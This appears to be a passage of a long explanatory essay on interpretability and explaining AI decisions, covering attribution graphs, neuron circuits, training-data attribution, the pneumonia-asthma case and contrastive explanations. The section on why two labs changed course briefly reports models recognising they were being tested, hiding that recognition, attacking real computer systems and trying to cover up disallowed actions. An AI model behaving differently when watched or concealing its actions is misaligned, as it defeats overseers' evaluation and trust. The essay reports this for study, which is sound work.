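Attention is a larger omission, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their small model completed with "DAG". The graph had clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to their first letters, but "National" seemed to have almost no influence. They suspect that the word mainly affected where the model directed its attention. If a lender used a language model to read applications, the graph might similarly fail to show why the model used a sentence about an old debt but not the next one, which said that the applicant had repaid it.

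### Circuits made of neurons

Many of these problems come from the substitute, so tracing the neurons themselves would avoid them. Earlier attempts to do this produced circuits too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, found that much of the difficulty came from how researchers had measured neurons. Earlier comparisons used the output of a whole block of neurons, after the model had mixed their contributions together. Using each neuron's own activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a less noisy way of estimating each neuron's contribution then closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

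Their main test was grammatical. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers ranked the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated contribution to this preference and kept only the top ones, setting all the others to their average activation. They then calculated how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no circuit) / (preference of the full model − preference with no circuit)

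"No circuit" means that every neuron is set to its average. Suppose the full model prefers "have" by 4 points, the model with no circuit by 0, and the model with only the circuit by 3.8. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the preference should disappear. With about 200 neurons, the circuit did nearly perfectly on both tests. A neuron that matters at two words counts twice in that total.

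Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. This makes it less likely that the Texas step was an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. Their method needed no second network or error nodes. The method still doesn't explain attention, because it also holds the attention patterns fixed when it estimates contributions.

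The figure of 200 also applies only to the choice between "have" and "has". Both are verbs, so whatever made the model predict a verb makes both words more likely and hardly affects the choice between them. A circuit for that choice can leave out most of what the model computed at that point in the sentence.

### More neurons in larger models

Preserving all of a model's predictions takes far more neurons. In November 2026, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons this takes in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It repeated the ablation of Tigges and colleagues, which keeps only the strongest activations on each token, and used their 2.9% rise in loss as the limit.

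Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, in which every neuron runs on every token.

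| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

If every neuron had a perfect label and a person could read one label per second, reading the labels for one token would take about four hours for the smallest Gemma model and 79 hours, about two working weeks, for the largest. A typical answer has hundreds of tokens, and the reader would still know nothing about how the neurons affected one another.

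The count is weak evidence about whether the neurons are readable. Inneratom-ai didn't test any labels, and a network could have 286,000 relevant neurons that each do one clear job. The count also doesn't show that explaining a particular answer takes that many neurons, because it is the number needed to keep the model's predictions nearly intact across ordinary text, a much stricter requirement than anyone places on an explanation.

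The test may also overstate how many neurons the model needs, because it kept neurons that fired strongly, and a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the output much. Choosing neurons by their effect might preserve the predictions with fewer. Limiting the rise in loss to 2.9% is also stricter for a larger model, because its loss starts lower. Factors other than size also affect the number of neurons needed, since the smallest Granite model needs more than the largest OLMo model, which has over three times as many parameters.

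### Why two laboratories changed course

For years, the most ambitious goal of this research was to reverse-engineer a whole network so that people could understand every part and how the parts work together. Two leading teams have now lowered the priority of that goal.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach. Autoencoders and similar tools left errors that showed no sign of going away, and superposition was also a problem, especially when a feature was spread over several layers. Models had also begun to work through long conversations and use outside tools, so there was much more computation to follow than in a single prediction.

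The team also cited self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, and the output hardly changes. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that the part did not help produce the original answer. This problem affects all the tests described above, since they all switch parts off or change them.

Google DeepMind's researchers had also seen others succeed with only a partial understanding of a model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found a rate of 0%, apparently because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers derived a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations to weaken this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model, and autoencoders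 had not given them a better vector.

The Google DeepMind team concluded that reverse-engineering should be "one bet among several" and that researchers should judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks. One commenter objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of the reasons were about urgency. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Some had also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they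 were not allowed to take, and investigators needed to know why.

One of Anthropic's tools summarizes a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the description. A description is good if the second copy can use it to rebuild the activations accurately. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had represented its situation as a test without this appearing in its output.

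These descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but they may not be faithful, because training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. Even an accurate description of what the activations contain doesn't establish that the model used that information in its answer.

Cammarata is far more optimistic about understanding whole networks. He believes the field took a detour when it began studying substitutes, and that researchers can now use AI agents to run experiments on a network's own neurons very quickly. He feels he mostly understands his retrained version of InceptionV1, and he reports finding readable neurons in language models with trillions of parameters.

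If he is right, two of Google DeepMind's reasons are much weaker, since neurons leave no reconstruction error and superposition would matter less than the team assumed. Self-repair and long chains of actions would be just as much of a problem. Anthropic's own researchers also had evidence for readable neurons when Lindsey wrote. Shone and Dunlap had reported in November that neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a model that has had extra training. The auditor looks for differences between each neuron and its counterpart in the original model, which is much less work than explaining the whole network.

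### A complete account or a short one

Anyone explaining a large model's decision must choose between a complete account that nobody can hold in mind and a summary that omits some of the causes. Google DeepMind's team thinks networks have some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team thinks most of the field's successes come from the legible structure, and it is willing to leave the rules of thumb unexplained.

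Leaving out the small contributions is usually harmless when the main factors point clearly to one outcome, but in a close case it can make the explanation point to the wrong one. Suppose a larger lender's network gives an applicant +1.2 for income, −0.9 for missed payments and −0.2 for a short time in the current job. These add up to +0.1, which would be enough for approval. But another 200 neurons respond weakly to the applicant's postcode and contribute −0.001 each, or −0.2 in total, so the final score is −0.1 and the lender refuses the application.

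The three main factors make up 92% of the total contribution by size, so a pruned graph could easily show them and drop the 200 neurons. The applicant would then receive three true statements about the model but not learn that the postcode had decided the case. An analyst who first grouped the neurons by what activates them, and only then pruned the graph, would see that the postcode contributes as much as time in the job. But this grouping requires labels for weakly firing neurons, which are the hardest to label reliably.

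Adding up the contributions that the summary omits is easier and needs no labels. Here they total −0.2, more than enough to turn an approval into a refusal, so the analyst knows that the summary is missing something decisive. A small total does not show that the summary is complete, because large omitted contributions can cancel each other out.

A complete graph would still cover only part of the causal history, because it begins with the prompt. It can show that Claude 3.5 Haiku connects Dallas with Texas, but not which training texts produced this connection.

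## Tracing a decision back to the training data

An analyst who wants to know why Claude 3.5 Haiku connects Dallas with Texas has to look at the texts the model learned from. A great many web pages mention both places, and each may have strengthened the connection a little. The same problem arises on a small scale with the lender's network, because every past borrower's record helped to set its nine parameters.

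Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing which real-world patterns a trained model uses for its outputs, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how training led to that model. Someone who reads the lender's nine parameters can work out any refusal by hand and still not know why training set the weight on B to −1 instead of −0.7. Most refused applicants only need to know about the prediction. But if the refusal depends on something that looks wrong, such as a postcode, they will want to know how the model came to use it.

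### Why training is hard to understand

Stein and Raidl base their comparison with complex systems in nature on three properties of training: sensitivity to the initial weights, feedback between the weights, and sensitivity to the training data.

Researchers draw the starting weights at random from a probability distribution. Stein and Raidl cite experiments from 2010 and 2015 that changed only the settings of this distribution. In one case, the same network learned with one setting but never settled on a solution with the other. In another, the error on test cases differed by up to 12%. Nobody has a general theory of which setting will work, so researchers often guess.

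The feedback comes from gradient descent, which calculates each weight's next step from the current values of all the weights. If the lender's network changes the weight on B from −1 to −0.7, any later change to B's own input weights will affect the score 30% less. Each step therefore changes the conditions for the next one. Researchers have found no usable formula for the result of this process in networks of realistic size. They generalise from experiments instead, so their conclusions have the usual weaknesses of statistical inference.

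A model's predictions depend on the order of its training data as well as their content. In a 2009 experiment on recognising shapes, a network's accuracy depended on whether it saw squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes, and on when it switched to the varied ones. Stein and Raidl also cite *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), in which Koh and Liang changed a single training image in a way that people could not see. This altered the trained network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

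These findings mostly concern predicting what training will do. Explaining a decision is somewhat easier, because training is over and an analyst can ask how the result would have differed without a particular training example.

### How much one example matters

The simplest case is a model that always predicts the mean of its training data. Trained on 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, it predicts 5. Without the 10 it would predict 3.75, so "because of the 10" is a reasonable answer to someone who asks why the prediction is so high. In a set of a million examples, removing one that is also 5 away from the mean moves the prediction by about five millionths, so no single example explains the prediction, even though all of them together determine it.

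A large group of examples can still help explain a prediction. If 100,000 of the million examples each lie 5 above the mean, removing them all lowers the prediction by 0.56. In the same way, a lender might find that the records from one branch had together shifted its model, even though no single record made a noticeable difference.

Removing examples one at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a model predicts the median, or middle value, of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 10. It predicts 4, and removing any one example doesn't change that. Removing all three 4s changes the prediction to 6. Similarly, if a fact appears on many web pages, removing any one page from a language model's training data may not change what the model says about it.

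The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it and train again, which is far too slow to repeat for every example. Koh and Liang adapted an older statistical tool, the influence function, to estimate the effect without retraining:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

- z is a training example, and t is the case whose prediction needs explaining.
- L is the loss, the model's error on one example.
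- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It lists, for each parameter, how fast the error on z would rise if that parameter increased slightly. ∇L(t) is the same list for t, and the small ᵀ turns it on its side so that the lists can be multiplied.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training data. It measures how sharply the average error would rise if the parameters moved, and so how firmly the data hold them in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives an example more influence where the data offer less resistance.

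The influence of a training example z on a test example t estimates how the model's error on t would change, per unit of added weight, if z counted slightly more in training. Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n, so removing z changes the error on t by about −1/n times the influence.

In the five-number model, if z is the 10 and the right answer for t is 3, the gradient of the squared error is 2 × (5 − 10) = −10 for z and 2 × (5 − 3) = 4 for t, and H is 2. The influence is −4 × ½ × −10 = 20, so the predicted change in error from removing the 10 is −20/5 = −4. The actual change is −3.44, from 4 to 0.56. The estimate is off because the formula is designed for tiny changes, and removing one of five examples is a large change.

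Large networks pose two further problems. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a network with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries, far too many to invert. The formula also assumes that the error surface is shaped like a single bowl and that training reached the bottom. Networks have far more irregular error surfaces, and researchers usually stop training before the bottom. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that, with the standard fixes for this second problem, the formula estimates something other than the effect of removing an example.

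Practical methods therefore approximate the Hessian. The crudest methods leave it out and compare the two gradients directly. A more careful method, K-FAC, approximates it using much smaller matrices for each layer.

### What attribution can do for language models

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's output. By 2024, researchers could apply it to fairly large language models. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For simple mathematical problems, the answer almost never appeared in them. The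 most influential documents for these problems often demonstrated a method, such as code for calculating a slope, and each document usually had less influence than for factual questions. Attribution may therefore be able to identify where a model got a fact such as the height of Mount Everest, but its solution to an equation usually has no such source.

The most accurate estimates since then come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which calculates influence exactly, without using the Hessian, by working back through every step of training. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model, and retrained it each time. Their predictions of the retrained models' losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

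Ilyas and Engstrom had to keep the model's starting weights and the order of the data fixed, because otherwise two models trained on identical data can differ by chance, and no method can attribute that difference to the data. They also needed training to be smooth, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the effect of that change. Many standard training routines are not smooth, but researchers can often build a version that is. Ilyas and Engstrom's result suggests that the effects of small changes to one particular training run can be quite predictable, although Stein and Raidl suspect that some learning opacity is irreducible.

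Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on a limited set of examples. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the much longer first stage, where attribution is less reliable. Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution in pretraining by training small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, an attribution method should rank them among the most influential training examples.

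The success rate varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while a keyword search scored 100%. Many of the high-ranking sentences without the pattern were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

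Attribution recovered facts poorly, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both halves of the fact. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. This is partly an artefact of the scoring, which favoured very short sentences like "Buenos Aires, October 23." But the model may also depend less than expected on sentences that state a fact. Removing the supporting sentences lowered its accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The removal also corrected some answers, because a model that has never seen "Warsaw" can't wrongly choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

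The source of a fact is harder to find when many training documents state it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned them from, and varied how many documents stated each fact. TRAK, an attribution method, found the right document about 90% of the time when only one stated each fact, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 did. A method related to K-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive made-up names.

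Yu and colleagues found that the relevant evidence was in a few tokens of each document and that averaging over the whole document obscured it. The usual loss made this worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For a token that the model predicts with 99% probability, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be with a loss based on the odds. Switching to that loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of source documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and the setting.

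Precision matters when tracing a model's behavior to its training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to find the training texts that made a model produce toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest attribution scores reduced toxicity by no more than a tenth, because high scores had gone not only to toxic passages but also to common function words and odd tokens in harmless texts. When the researchers worked with short stretches of text instead of whole documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

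### Matching text instead of estimating influence

A quicker approach is to look for the model's words in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool, *OLMoTrace*, that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. They sorted all 4.6 trillion tokens in advance, as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can look up a phrase without reading through the data. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool displayed training documents containing the same words. Readers could follow a link to the original web page and judge whether to trust it.

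Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it. Common phrases appear in many texts, and a model could have produced the sentence without training on any particular one of those texts. Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens but often lost the source of passages longer than 15 tokens when variables in the code had been renamed.

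Matlin and colleagues distinguish several claims that an explainer using these tools could easily confuse. A high influence score supports the claim that a document contributed to the decision, under the method's assumptions. A feature common to the top documents suggests what the model learned from them, but the model may depend on something else they share. Changing the data and retraining can establish that the data made a difference, but the explainer may still be wrong about why.

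Influence scores cannot safely replace that retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers reweighted or removed the data. Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim and leave out the others. In a dispute over whether a company copied a writer's work, both sides would have a motive to do this.

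### The asthma patients

Even a perfect list of influential examples may not explain why a pattern is in the data. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which Caruana had worked on. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of assigning a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum.

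The project also tested a program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

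Attribution would have led an analyst to accurate records of asthma patients who survived. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues reanalysed has 46 input variables, but none of them records intensive care. To explain why asthma patients in the data died less often, someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma. Few people accept a statistic like this as an explanation without a cause behind it.

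The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to correct it. But they decided not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what other patterns might need correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate risk score for each input variable and for a few pairs of variables. Doctors can view each score as a graph. The asthma graph showed the old error, which they could correct by setting that score to zero. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons.

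*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* applies the same kind of model to pneumonia records and looks for jumps in risk. A patient's underlying risk should rise smoothly with the amount of urea in the blood, so a jump in the recorded risk at a particular level probably means that doctors change the treatment there.

### Patterns that people can't see

A doctor can recognise the word "asthma", but networks that classify images also use patterns that people cannot see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. For example, changes too small for people to notice can make a network label a photo of a dog "cat".

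Many researchers had regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the tiny changes contained real information. They altered each image in a training set until a network assigned it to another class, then labeled it as that class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labeled as cats. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered photos with good accuracy. Since the visible content of the training images did not match their labels, the network must have learned from patterns that people can't see. Those patterns also had to be present in real photos of cats, or they would not have helped in the test.

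*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and gets the same result, but argues that this result does not account for every adversarial example. Some exploit a blind spot in one network and do not fool other networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured images of this kind, the attacked network again labelled about 86% of them correctly. Attacks that made very small changes often exploited such blind spots, while stronger attacks mostly used the predictive patterns.

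This limits what an explanation of an image classifier can offer. "It has pointed ears" may be true of the photo and may have contributed to the output, but part of the reason can be a pattern that nobody could name or point to. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that people who want explanations that are meaningful and true of the model have to change how they train it. Methods that tidy up the explanation afterwards hide patterns that the model uses.

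### Many models for the same data

Training data are also usually consistent with more than one model. Suppose that in a lender's records, everyone with an income below €2,500 missed at least two payments and later defaulted, while everyone else missed fewer payments and repaid. A model that refuses people with incomes below €2,500 and a model that refuses people with two or more missed payments both fit these records perfectly. But if an applicant earns €2,000 and has never missed a payment, the first model will refuse the loan and the second will approve it.

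Real records are less tidy, but they also leave several models plausible. Input variables often rise and fall together, so different combinations of them predict about equally well. Random variation in the outcomes makes good models harder to tell apart. If a model is right in 80% of 1,000 test cases, its true accuracy could easily be two percentage points higher or lower. Training a neural network from different starting weights also produces different parameters.

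Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. In an interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin explains that an input variable may be important in one good model and irrelevant in another. A lender can therefore truthfully tell an applicant, "You were refused because of your income," even though it could have used an equally accurate model that ignored income. Rudin recommends examining the whole set of good models to see which variables matter in all of them.

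Rudin mainly argues that a large set of good models will often include a simple one. She says that data on loans, criminal risk and many health problems are too noisy to support a very complex model. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on events after the application, such as losing a job, and a more complex model can't recover that missing information. She and her collaborators have proved that, under quite general conditions, noise lets simple models perform as well as complex ones.

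She first saw this while working on New York's power grid, where a complex model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the simple models and with the data, and accuracy rose well above the complex model's.

The medical results mostly support her. A readable model can evidently match an opaque one on such data, though the simplest models may not. On a second task from Caruana and colleagues, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model scored 78.33% on the same measure as before and the best opaque model 78.35%. Logistic regression, which is simpler still, scored 75.2%, and it had also done clearly worse than the neural network on one of the pneumonia datasets.

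The argument is much weaker for images and language. A clear photo contains nearly everything needed to tell a cat from a dog, so noise does not limit what a complex model can gain in the same way. The inputs are also harder to use in a simple model. An additive model of pneumonia is readable because "age" and "asthma" mean something by themselves, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing without its neighbours. Koh and Liang noted in 2017 that the best models for recognising images and speech were complicated neural networks, and the strongest image and language models still are neural networks. Ameisen and colleagues built a readable copy of a small language model, and it often disagreed with the original, which gives an idea of how much a readable model can miss.

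A lender that uses an opaque model to refuse loans should therefore be able to show that a readable model would predict repayment less well. Chatbots have no readable alternative of similar quality yet, so explanations of their answers have to come from methods that study the opaque model and its training data.

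## Working out which contrast the person is asking about

Examining a model and its training data usually reveals more causes than people want in an explanation. Even the refusal by the lender's small network had more than a dozen, if each parameter counts as one. To decide which causes to include, the explainer needs to know what the person asking expected to happen instead.

### Facts and foils

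A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks instead of not robbing them, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, credits the philosopher Alan Garfinkel with using this story to argue that an explanation depends on a set of alternatives.

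Researchers call what happened the fact and the alternative it is contrasted with the foil. The psychologist Denis Hilton thought that every why-question has a foil, and Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, quote his remark that each one contains an implicit "rather than". The main argument for this view is that people tend to ask why when something surprises them, which means they expected something else. The foil is then a clue to what they don't know.

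People often leave the foil unspoken, and the right answer can depend on it. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" If the foil is leaving the door closed, "Because she was hot" is a good answer. But it doesn't explain why she opened the door instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either.

The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber dispute Hilton's claim. They think some people ask why out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and want an unbroken chain of causes that shows how something came about. They agree that people who ask about an unexpected event usually have a foil. Someone who disputes a refusal almost certainly did not expect it, and so probably has a foil in mind.

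### What separates the fact from the foil

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed that an answer to "Why this rather than that?" should cite a cause of "this" (the fact) that has no counterpart in the case of "that" (the foil). Suppose Smith has developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones has not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, but only if Jones never had syphilis.

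David Lewis had suggested a slightly different test, in which the answer cites a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil. His example was his own visit to Monash University in Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Lipton objected that this would still be true if Oxford had also invited Lewis, even though Monash's invitation would then no longer explain his choice. The explainer therefore has to cite something that actually differed between the fact and the foil.

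Another philosopher, Temple, doubted that contrastive questions are special, arguing that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that this would make the answer much too long. Someone explaining why a barn burned down and did not stay standing would have to list every cause of the fire, including the oxygen in the air, when the person asking wants to hear about the cigarette in the hay.

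Lipton's test still needs a rule for which absences matter. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but this has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. The test also lacks a method for cases where the fact and the foil differ in several ways, some of which work against each other.

Miller's survey applies the idea to an imaginary program that identifies arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) in pictures. The program goes by a few properties, including these:

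| Property | Spider | Beetle | Bee | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Number of eyes | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Number of wings | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If a user asks why a program labeled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle", the program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The user doesn't need a full definition of a spider. If the question is why "bee" rather than "fly", a good answer is the number of wings, because bees and flies have the same number of legs and eyes. Knowing the contrast doesn't always narrow the answer to one difference. Spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, so the program may still have to choose which difference to mention.

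Eight legs would not explain why the program chose "spider" over another eight-legged animal, such as a scorpion. In Miller's dialogue, the user asks why the animal isn't an octopus, which can also have eight legs. The program answers that it only classifies arthropods. Nothing in the picture explains this contrast, because the program could never have given the label "octopus". Similarly, a loan applicant who expected a smaller loan may ask why they were refused instead. If the model can only approve or refuse the full amount, the explanation is that the lender didn't set it up to offer smaller loans.

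### Using the foil to filter causes

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) showed how a computer can use the foil to filter the causes of an agent's action. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Because these are readable, the causes of an action are easy to find, but there are often too many of them.

In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from a kitchen, for which it needs a staff card, decent coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If a user asks why it fetched its own card, the unfiltered answer has six parts:

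- It wants coffee from the kitchen.
- A staff card is available.
- It has its own card.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The user might instead ask why the agent fetched its own card rather than a colleague's. The program stores the agent's options as a tree in which each choice is a fork. It finds the fork where the fact and the foil separate, which here is the choice of card. It then removes the goals, conditions and choices further up the tree, because they apply equally to both cards. Two of the six parts remain: the agent has its own card, and it prefers to use that card.

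The program also removes the conditions that made earlier actions possible. Winikoff reasons that when someone asks about an action, it is the first one that surprised them, so they have no questions about what came before.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the user asks why the agent fetched its card rather than going to the shop, the fork is at the top of the tree, and the filter removes nothing. If the user names no foil, the program checks every alternative the agent could have chosen at that point and keeps any part relevant to at least one of them. In this example, that again means keeping all six parts, so the program needs the user's intended foil to shorten the answer.

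An explanation can be much shorter when the foil is known. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared full explanations with contrastive ones. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became.

### Testing the shorter answers on people

Winikoff then used an online survey to test whether people benefit from the shorter answers. Of the 161 responses, he excluded 30 from people who had failed one or both attention checks and another 27 from people who had given inconsistent answers about trust. The remaining 104 people were in three groups. One group saw full explanations, one saw contrastive explanations, and one saw none.

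Everyone read about two simulated systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a drone that helps with search and rescue. Each system did something sensible in three scenarios. Participants rated their trust in the system and said whether they thought it had done the right thing. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and said which they preferred.

People who had seen contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who had seen full ones. On a five-point scale, their median trust rating was 3.5 compared with 3.0 for the pancake robot, and 3.67 compared with 3.17 for the drone. If the type of explanation had no effect, differences at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time for the robot and about 4% of the time for the drone, so the evidence for the drone is weaker.

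Neither contrastive nor full explanations produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex reduce confidence. The advantage of contrastive explanations over full ones may therefore come mostly from avoiding this loss of confidence.

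Higher trust is also good only if the system deserves it. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so the experiment didn't test whether contrastive answers help people notice a bad decision. Participants did not rate the contrastive explanations as significantly better in quality or level of detail. Those who read them felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios.

Their preferences varied with the scenario:

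| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive answer | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| The robot mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| The robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| The drone flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
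| The drone handed over supplies | It was with the responder, had the supplies and had not yet delivered them | No clear preference |
| The drone flew towards the depot | It was not at the depot and had no supplies | No clear preference |

### When the explainer guesses the wrong foil

Winikoff accounts plausibly for the spatula result. The program's explanation answered the question of why the robot used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready. But few people expect a robot to toss a pancake. Anyone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment would have found "I have a spatula" useless, while the full explanation included the reason they wanted.

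The charging station example seems to involve a similar mistake. The foil was charging the battery straight away, so the program answered that the drone was not yet at the station. But the drone had just accepted a request to guide a rescuer, so a reader would more naturally wonder why it flew off to charge instead of doing that. The reason was its low battery, which the contrastive answer left out. Winikoff did not ask participants which alternatives they had in mind, so in both cases the wrong foil is only a likely explanation.

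A lender can make the same mistake. Suppose it uses a simpler model than before, with the applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments − 1

The lender approves anyone with a score of 0 or more. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant asks why, and might be thinking of either of these cases:

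| What the applicant is wondering | The other case | Its score | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour? | €30,000, no missed payments | 0.2 | The missed payment |
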